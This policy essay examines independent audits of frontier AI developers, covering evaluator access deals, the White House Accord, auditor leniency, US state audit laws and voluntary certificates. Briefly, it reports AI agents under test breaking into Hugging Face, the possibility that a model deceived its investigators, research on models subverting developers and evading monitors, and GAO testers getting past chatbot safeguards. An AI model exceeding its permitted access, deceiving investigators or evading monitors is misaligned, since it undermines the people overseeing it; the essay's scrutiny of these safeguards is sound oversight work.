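The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, expects outside assessors to do less. Its report covers tests of frontier models and their safeguards, but excludes broader AI auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. The report describes three purposes for these tests. Assessors can confirm the developer's own evaluation by repeating tests, examining their design, or checking that the evidence supports the conclusion. They can challenge the evaluation with their own methods, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. They can also provide expertise that the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons.

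An assessor who lends expertise to the developer may make the model safer, but is then helping with the developer's own work, and a hospital buying the model should not count this as an audit. Confirming the developer's results is more useful to an outsider. For example, a developer might report that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, and an assessor who repeats the test may find that a small change in its wording puts the model above the threshold.

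The forum's caution is reasonable, because few organisations can do this work well, no technical standards exist for it, and testing a model far below any dangerous threshold may waste scarce experts' time. But the forum's approach lets the developer choose when outsiders come in and how deeply they look. An assessor asked to test a model's safeguards, for example, has no reason to check who can access its weights.

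OpenAI took much the same view until recently. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, uses the term the same way.

European rules also focus on the model. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. According to Homewood and colleagues, the code's third draft also recommended that companies assess whether they will keep to their frameworks, but a company can make that assessment without an outsider.

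### Reviews of developers' own risk reports

The longest published series of reviews that go beyond testing concerns Anthropic. In 2025, the company wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". METR (2025) reviewed the argument and received both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. According to METR's full review, Anthropic also gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. The description fits, but three of that paper's authors work for METR, so the classification is not entirely independent.

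METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research.

A review of this kind mainly examines the developer's own argument. It can show that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, but is less likely to uncover facts the developer left out. Readers also have to trust the reviewer about evidence that stays private. In its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used the models. METR saw some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was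 right to withhold it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could read internal documents and talk to the people who made a decision instead of waiting for a report about it. Amodei said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

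According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted tighter terms, and as late as 5 October were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The difficulty is real, since a fact about training can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

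By late November, the public knew the terms of three engagements in some detail.

| Engagement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher from each, for three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
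| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six researchers | Company laptops, office space, and tools roughly like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic cannot block publication but may request removals in narrow categories, which METR can discuss publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

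The summer engagement was a pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received the summary. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most open of the three. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic may ask METR to remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

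On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion. The work covers unreleased and internal models, which guards against auditing only the best-behaved product. But Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

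The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's own wording supports him, since the company says it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor who became suspicious might have to ask for access that an employee would already have.

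Staff numbers also limit what an audit can cover. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That seems right for an audit of the whole company, but six people can thoroughly investigate a few well-chosen questions, which is Apollo's assignment.

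The engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI provide much of the access AAL-2 calls for, a few months later than Brundage and colleagues forecast, but they are not yet AAL-2 audits of either company. METR's published work on Anthropic's August report covers only particular sections. OpenAI's initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so the security of the weights may get little attention. Apollo's four-month engagement runs until about March 2027. AAL-3 requires a multi-year commitment and authority to examine any area of concern, and none of the announced terms go that far, so the early 2027 forecast for AAL-3 now looks optimistic.

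### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models and keeps controls on them, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

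The accord covers how companies operate, so as written it goes further than testing a model before release. It also extends the promise of outside scrutiny to companies that had not joined the September pledges. However, it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but this doesn't weaken her objection. One company could admit six specialists for four months, while another paid a consultancy to spend two weeks confirming that its monitoring software was switched on. Both could tell the hospital that an independent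 evaluator had assessed their controls.

OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. They may well fulfill it, but only because the accord requires so little. A buyer would have to read the scope of each assessment to know how much assurance the signature provides.

### When a finding expires

An audit finding describes particular systems on particular dates. METR's March 2026 review, for instance, applies to the version of Anthropic's report that METR received on 3 March. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, evaluators assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise, and the evaluators published their summary on 22 October. By then OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Readers therefore could not tell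 from the summary how secure the system was at the time of publication.

A new model can invalidate a finding because training may give it abilities that its predecessor lacked. The old test results do not show whether the new model can plan a cyberattack, or whether filters designed for the old model will work on the new one. A finding can sometimes carry over, and Anthropic argued in 2025 that its sabotage assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. This is sensible if the limits are clear and somebody checks that each new model falls within them. Otherwise, the developer alone decides how long a favorable finding remains valid.

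Suppose a developer releases a new model every 13 weeks, and an auditor needs six weeks to test it and two to write the report. Even if she starts on release day, her report will describe the current model for only five weeks. A finding about how the company stores model weights or approves releases could stay accurate through several releases, so company-level audits may give buyers longer-lasting information, although each one costs more.

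Brundage and colleagues propose checking each practice as often as it is likely to change. Auditors would examine governance and security once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. Each finding would name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these changed materially. Homewood and colleagues note a drawback of fixed dates, which is that staff may behave better when they know a review is coming. Tying reviews to releases makes that better behaviour useful, but developers will resist reviews that could delay a launch.

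There is no agreed definition of a material change. If every adjustment to a filter suspended the finding, the hospital would receive so many notices that its staff would stop reading them. If only a new model suspended it, the developer could loosen the filter for medical questions and keep its favourable report. Notice of a change also has to pass from the developer to the auditor, and then through the software supplier to the hospital, which may keep relying on the old report until the notice arrives.

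## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

A favourable audit report is useful to the hospital only if the auditor would have failed a worse developer. Auditors have less reason to fail a developer that chooses them, pays them and decides whether to give them access again. AI evaluators commonly work under these conditions, which the new American laws on auditors only partly change.

### What leniency does to a certificate

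Suppose 100 developers apply for a certificate, and 40 of them are safe. The auditor passes 95% of the safe ones, which is 38. If it also passes 10% of the 60 unsafe ones, which is 6, then 38 of the 44 certified developers are safe, or 86%. If it passes 60% of the unsafe ones, another 36 developers get the certificate, and only 38 of 74 are safe, or 51%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(safe | pass) = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − s) × q),

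where s is the share of developers that are safe, p is the pass rate for safe developers and q is the pass rate for unsafe ones.

| Unsafe developers that pass | Certified developers | Chance that a certified developer is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 100% |
| 10% | 44 | 86% |
| 30% | 56 | 68% |
| 60% | 74 | 51% |
| 95% | 95 | 40% |

The hospital would put the chance at 40% without any certificate, so in the last row the certificate tells it nothing.

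A lenient auditor also reduces a developer's reward for becoming safe. Suppose the hospital would pay $100,000 more for a developer it knew to be safe than for one it knew to be unsafe, and when unsure, it scales this premium by the probability that the developer is safe. With the strict auditor, a pass is worth about $83,000 more than a fail. Improving its practices raises a developer's chance of passing from 10% to 95%, for an average gain of about $70,000. With the lenient auditor, a pass is worth only $44,000 more than a fail, and improving raises the chance of passing only from 60% to 95%. The average gain falls to about $15,000, which may not cover the cost of improving.

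One lenient auditor can do this damage if buyers can't tell which auditor issued a certificate, because the unsafe developers will all go to that auditor. Strict auditors are not enough if developers can hide failed audits. An unsafe developer that tries three strict auditors has a 27% chance of passing at least one, if the auditors' mistakes are independent. About 16 of the 60 unsafe developers would then get a certificate, along with nearly all the safe ones, and the chance that a certified developer is safe would fall from 86% to 71%.

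### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there have to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They applied it to 233 of 473 factories, picked at random, for two years, while the others continued as before.

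Under the new rules, the experimenters assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so a factory could not pick a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Technicians returned to a random 20% of the measuring points soon after the auditor and measured again. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with these back-checks also earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, while independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many were adjusted or invented. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so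 the improvement came from the rules and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on a scale that combines several air and water pollutants. This modest average effect came mainly from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face heavy penalties. Honest reports probably mattered to them because the regulator could order a factory to close.

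The experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks. Pollution is easier to re-measure than most of what an AI auditor examines. A second auditor can still repeat a model test or recheck a sample of security logs. If an AI auditor falsified five test results and back-checkers repeated a random 20% of her tests, they would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the five. But they could not check her opinion of a developer's release process this way, because two honest experts might disagree about it.

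### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In the years before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl explains how this arrangement favoured leniency. If an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency.

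In 2006, the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011). It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. Rating agencies had official recognition, so a state licence gives no protection if licensed firms still compete to please the companies they rate.

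Reputation didn't protect investors either. Scholl argues that an agency that refused to join in would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival. Auditors of company accounts have sometimes suffered more. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose books it had approved. But Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and cites a fine of just $745,000 for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Regulators could face the same problem with AI auditors if closing one left nobody to do its work.

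Buyers may put even less pressure on AI auditors to be strict than investors put on rating agencies. Investors lost their own money when the ratings proved wrong, whereas much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who never bought it. Scholl suspects that some AI buyers would prefer a verifier with minimal requirements, because they would take its use as a sign that the developer focuses on features.

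### How AI evaluators depend on developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) criticized safety claims for resting on companies' own evaluations or on outsiders the companies had selected. American AI developers mostly admit auditors by choice, whereas Gujarat's factories were required to by law. An evaluator that annoys a developer may lose access to models it cannot study elsewhere.

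Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recounts hearing that evaluators feel they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in, and she asks what they avoid saying as a result. An evaluator could give in to this pressure without saying anything false, for example by leaving a sensitive question out of its plan or calling a serious weakness an area for improvement.

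METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an auditor can also depend on the developer's tools. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR had to examine about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. This was far more than its staff could read, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. That took about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The work took six days instead of the planned two, and Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

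A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They disclosed this weakness. Nothing suggests that the free credits changed their findings, but readers cannot check this independently. An outside fund could have paid for the computing. Using a rival company's model would have removed the conflict over the tool, but would have sent OpenAI's internal records to a competitor.

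Evaluators can also help with work they might later have to audit. Goodfire, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will publish its findings. The work could make the models safer, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit corrections it had suggested.

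These evaluators would be hard to replace. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in June that a certified ecosystem of assessors did not yet exist and would take several years to build. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter on how to protect independence in the meantime. They want evaluators to control what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest, and developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Of these proposals, giving several groups access would help most with the pressure Saurous described, because one cautious evaluator could not keep a bad finding from the public.

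### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405, one of two laws on AI auditors that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, covers anyone who sells an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors and bans unregistered ones from 1 January 2029. To register, an auditor describes its services and methods and lists any accreditation it has. The act does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence, so registration is much weaker than a licence. Reviews that are not about compliance with state law may fall outside the act.

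Registered auditors must follow rules on independence, some of which leave noticeable gaps.

| Rule in AB 1405 | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| An auditor may not have a financial or other interest likely to impair its independence | Reasonable payment from the company it audits |
| An auditor may not evaluate its own work | Advising one developer and auditing another |
| A person may not audit work that she was materially responsible for at the company in the past 12 months | Auditing a former employer's unrelated work |
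| A person may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit | Applying for a job there once the audit is over |

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The signed act dropped this restriction, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can give it a favourable report and apply for a job the next month. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead of the act's.

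The auditor has to describe what it could not examine and any important gaps in its access, which would help the hospital judge how much to rely on the report. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. This works only if somebody notices a problem, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat uncovered false readings without anyone having to complain.

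SB 813 creates a smaller group of approved auditors, the independent verification organisations (IVOs). The state will designate them for their expertise in assessing AI risks and can suspend or end the designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a false statement in an audit report or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. No developer has to hire one, according to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

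An IVO may accept payment from the developer at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a pass, but the auditor can still fear losing future contracts. Suppose an audit earns it a profit of $200,000 a year and both sides expect four more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, writing it reduces the auditor's expected profit by $400,000, even though the fee for this year's audit stays the same.

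Some commentary describes an earlier version of SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also records. That version would have let the state's Attorney General designate private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that developers with a certificate had taken reasonable care. The signed law omits both provisions. Under it, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

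Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, then moved up the agency's deadlines. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires, and the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier. The order did not move the ban on unregistered auditors, who can keep working until the end of 2028. It also asked for advice on whether large developers should have to let IVOs into their offices and have their safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified.

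The agency's November recommendations would go much further than the two signed laws. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures. The IVOs would have enough access to assess models continuously and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News reports. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was no longer independent or competent enough. The agency recommends only that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would stop developers from picking lenient ones. The signed laws provide for neither central payment nor routine back-checks.

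### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Illinois has the stronger audit requirement but weaker rules on who may perform the audit. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an auditor each year. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, show competence that includes access to experts in frontier-model safety, and share no financial interest with the developer. James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that the act provides no licence or registry for auditors and no board to discipline those whose work is poor.

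The Malackowskis run AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, and would benefit if the state created a formal profession, but their account of the shortage is persuasive. Large accounting firms know how to compare a company's conduct with written rules, but they have to build expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research ties to developers. The Malackowskis say the act forbids those ties. That reading seems too broad, since a research partnership doesn't always involve a shared financial interest, though free computing credits would be a harder case.

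Connecticut is trying a voluntary pilot lasting several years, in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit them and report to federal overseers. The IVO would have to judge whether a company's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, as well as whether the company follows them.

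| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who may do it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | The company | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Law |
| California, SB 813 | No | The company | IVOs that the state has designated | Law |
| California, November recommendations | Yes | Possibly the state | Licensed IVOs | Needs new legislation |
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | Auditors who meet a general test of competence and independence | Law |
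| Connecticut | No | The company | Up to five approved IVOs | Pilot |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | The developer | Licensed IVOs | Bill in Congress |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

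Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will stage voluntary tests to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both can be right, because an annual audit in Illinois might stop a developer from avoiding scrutiny but still become routine if the auditor depends on the developer for next year's contract.

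### Private verifiers or public inspectors

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a market in private regulators in 2023. The government would decide the outcomes it wanted and license private organisations to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one. For example, the government might require that a model give a beginner no meaningful help with a biological weapon, and let the licensed organisations decide how to test for this. An organisation that found a more revealing test could use it without waiting for a new law. Hadfield also sat on the expert panel that advised California on its November recommendations.

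The non-profit Fathom, which sponsored an earlier version of SB 813, promotes a similar model. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments cannot keep pace with the technology and that companies cannot be trusted to assess themselves. Fathom therefore wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be separate. It also wants verifiers to use their own methods to test models, instead of just confirming that a developer did what it promised. This would address a weakness of compliance reviews, which a developer with lax rules of its own can pass.

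Critics accept much of this but object to developers paying their verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that verifiers will have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Scholl also objects to random assignment, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier but would also end the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. He expects verifiers to compete instead on speed and price while enforcing the lowest standard the government allows.

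Gujarat's audit scheme offers a partial answer to Scholl. Auditors there could not compete for factories, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A state could similarly give more assignments or higher fees to verifiers whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, at least for findings that others can repeat. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk.

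Pooled funding is a milder reform. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A fund could have bought the computing for METR's investigation. It would do less to relieve the pressure Saurous described, since a developer that doesn't pay an evaluator directly can still refuse to let it return. Removing that pressure requires giving the evaluator a legal right of access or an assignment the developer cannot refuse.

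Direct government review would remove the commercial relationship between auditor and developer, because a public inspector does not need repeat business. A law can also give the inspector the power to demand documents. A government body can test products without asking the developer, as the GAO did when it covertly tested four companies' chatbots for help with terrorist attacks. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO researchers got past the safeguards of all four. But covert tests cover only products that customers can already use, so an inspector still needs access to unreleased models and internal records.

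Some governments have begun to build this capacity. The EU set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. The panel can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes a proposed state ballot initiative that would create a seven-member AI safety commission. Companies would have to send the commission their safety plans and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities.

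The main argument against public inspectors is that they would know less than the people they inspect. Governments would have to compete with developers for scarce specialists, probably while offering lower salaries. Elected officials could also press an inspector to go easy on a favoured company or be harsh with an unpopular one. Private verifiers aren't fully free of political pressure either, because the government that licenses them can threaten to withdraw the licence.

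The two approaches can work together. Licensed private teams could do most of the audits, while a public body assigned the teams, held their fees and repeated a sample of their tests. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat, and it would need far fewer government specialists than direct inspection of every developer. Assignment would achieve little at first because there are so few evaluators. If a state had licensed four, but two had advised the developer and a third lacked the right expertise, it could send only the fourth. Until more evaluators exist, repeating a sample of their tests would probably do more to keep them strict than assigning them at random.

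## Voluntary certificates and product labels

Companies can buy certificates from private bodies without waiting for a state to license AI auditors, and both developers on the hospital's shortlist may already display one. A certificate's usefulness to the hospital depends on what the certifier examined. Some certificates cover how a company manages its AI work, while others cover one model's training data or a finished product, and the badges can look similar.

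### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its work. According to Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the standard sets requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system.

The company first chooses the scope, which could be everything it does with AI or only one service that it sells to businesses. Within that scope, it decides who is responsible for what, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and chooses controls. The standard lists controls to consider, such as keeping a record of where data came from, and the company must justify in writing any that it leaves out. The company then audits itself, and its managers review the results.

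An outside certifier examines the system in two stages. It reads the documents to see whether the system is complete, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If the company corrects any serious failures, it receives a certificate that normally lasts three years. The certifier returns about once a year for a shorter surveillance audit and repeats the full examination before the certificate expires. A company typically needs six to twelve months to prepare for and pass the first examination.

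Suppose one of the hospital's developers has a rule that a named manager must sign a risk assessment before any model goes on sale. The certifier picks ten releases and finds ten signed assessments. This is good evidence that staff follow the rule, which the hospital could not have learned from a trial. But the certifier did not test the ten models, and the manager may have signed an assessment that accepted a serious risk. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a fairly reckless one could both qualify.

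### Reading the scope

Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January of that year, under a headline about certification "for responsible AI". The headline is less exact than the text, which describes the certificate as covering the company's AI management system and confirming that Anthropic has a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The hospital can conclude that Anthropic has policies for designing and deploying its AI systems and that an outsider examined them, but not that the outsider found any version of Claude safe.

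Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains the limits of its certificate more fully. The certificate covers AWS's process for managing AI "over a specified scope of services", which it lists, and AWS says customers do not become certified by association. If the hospital's software supplier runs its product on a certified AWS service, it still has no certificate of its own, although AWS suggests the supplier may find one easier to get.

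The hospital would therefore need to check whether the list of services includes the one it is buying. Even then, the developer may have left out the research machines that store its unreleased weights, and a reader could not tell this from the badge alone.

AWS's certifier is Schellman, the audit firm whose chief executive criticised the White House Accord for not defining a qualified auditor. Such definitions do exist for ISO/IEC 42001, so the hospital can at least find out whether a qualified firm did the work. The US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited Schellman, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a separate standard for the competence and impartiality of bodies that certify AI management systems.

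The certificate lasts three years, so a developer that releases a new model every 13 weeks will release 12 before it expires. This matters a good deal if the hospital treats the certificate as a judgement on the latest model, but little if it wants to know whether managers sign risk assessments, since the surveillance audits check such routines.

### Fairly Trained and licensed data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit, awards its *Licensed Model Certification* to generative AI models whose developers had permission to use all of the training data. Each item must come from a rights-holder who supplied it for training under a contract, carry a suitable open licence, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. Fairly Trained refuses models that rely on fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence, even if a court accepts that the copying was fair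 use.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported at the launch that applicants also need a procedure for checking the copyright status of data they get from others and a log of the data used in each training project. According to VentureBeat, the review consists of an online form, a longer written submission and possible follow-up questions. In 2024, companies with more than $10 million in annual revenue paid $500 to apply and $6,000 a year once certified, while smaller companies could pay as little as $500 a year.

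These fees are tiny compared with the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even the most limited audit of a frontier developer. For $6,000, a reviewer can read the developer's account of its data and question the odd parts. The reviewer can hardly reconstruct the training, and can't easily rule out a scraped collection that the developer left out of the log, so the certificate probably still depends largely on the developer's word.

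Nine companies that made images, music and singing voices held the certificate when the scheme began in January 2024, and five more companies received it that March. Developers that trained general-purpose models on pages scraped from the web could not qualify without replacing much of their data, so the hospital may find that neither model on its shortlist has the certificate. A certificate would also not resolve the hospital's concern about medical files, because a medical publisher could license case reports that describe real patients, and a model trained on them would still meet the copyright requirements.

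### AIUC-1 and AI agents

The hospital's software supplier might instead show a certificate for its own product. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks through other software. The company behind it, AIUC, also sells insurance. Cabahu's *axigetik*, an advertisement for help with certification, counts 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors review the supplier's controls every year and test the agent at least every three months.

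Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The company and the auditors agree which agent, tools and data flows to examine, and the company gathers documents. Testers then look for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to deliberate attack. BSI, a British certifier, is one of the firms that audit the company's controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A successful applicant receives a certificate, a full report with the test results, and a badge for its website or sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

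Certified products include the coding assistant Cursor and a customer-service agent from Ada. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* states that AIUC-1 verifies "a specific AI system or product". Testing at this level is useful to a hospital buying letter-writing software, because it could reveal that the software invents a medicine or sends a letter to the wrong address. It would show much less about how another company trained the underlying model and who can copy its weights.

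The applicant pays for the certificate. The security writer Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they lose money if a certified agent causes losses. That reason applies only to losses AIUC insures. Zeltser treats the report as useful evidence and advises buyers to check that it names model versions and tools. A report that describes its scope only as "the agent" probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

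### Who wanted TRUSTe's seal

Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known of several bodies that certified sites as trustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compares certified and uncertified sites without relying on TRUSTe's judgement. It uses results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's robots checked downloads for spyware and entered a new email address into each site's forms to see whether spam arrived.

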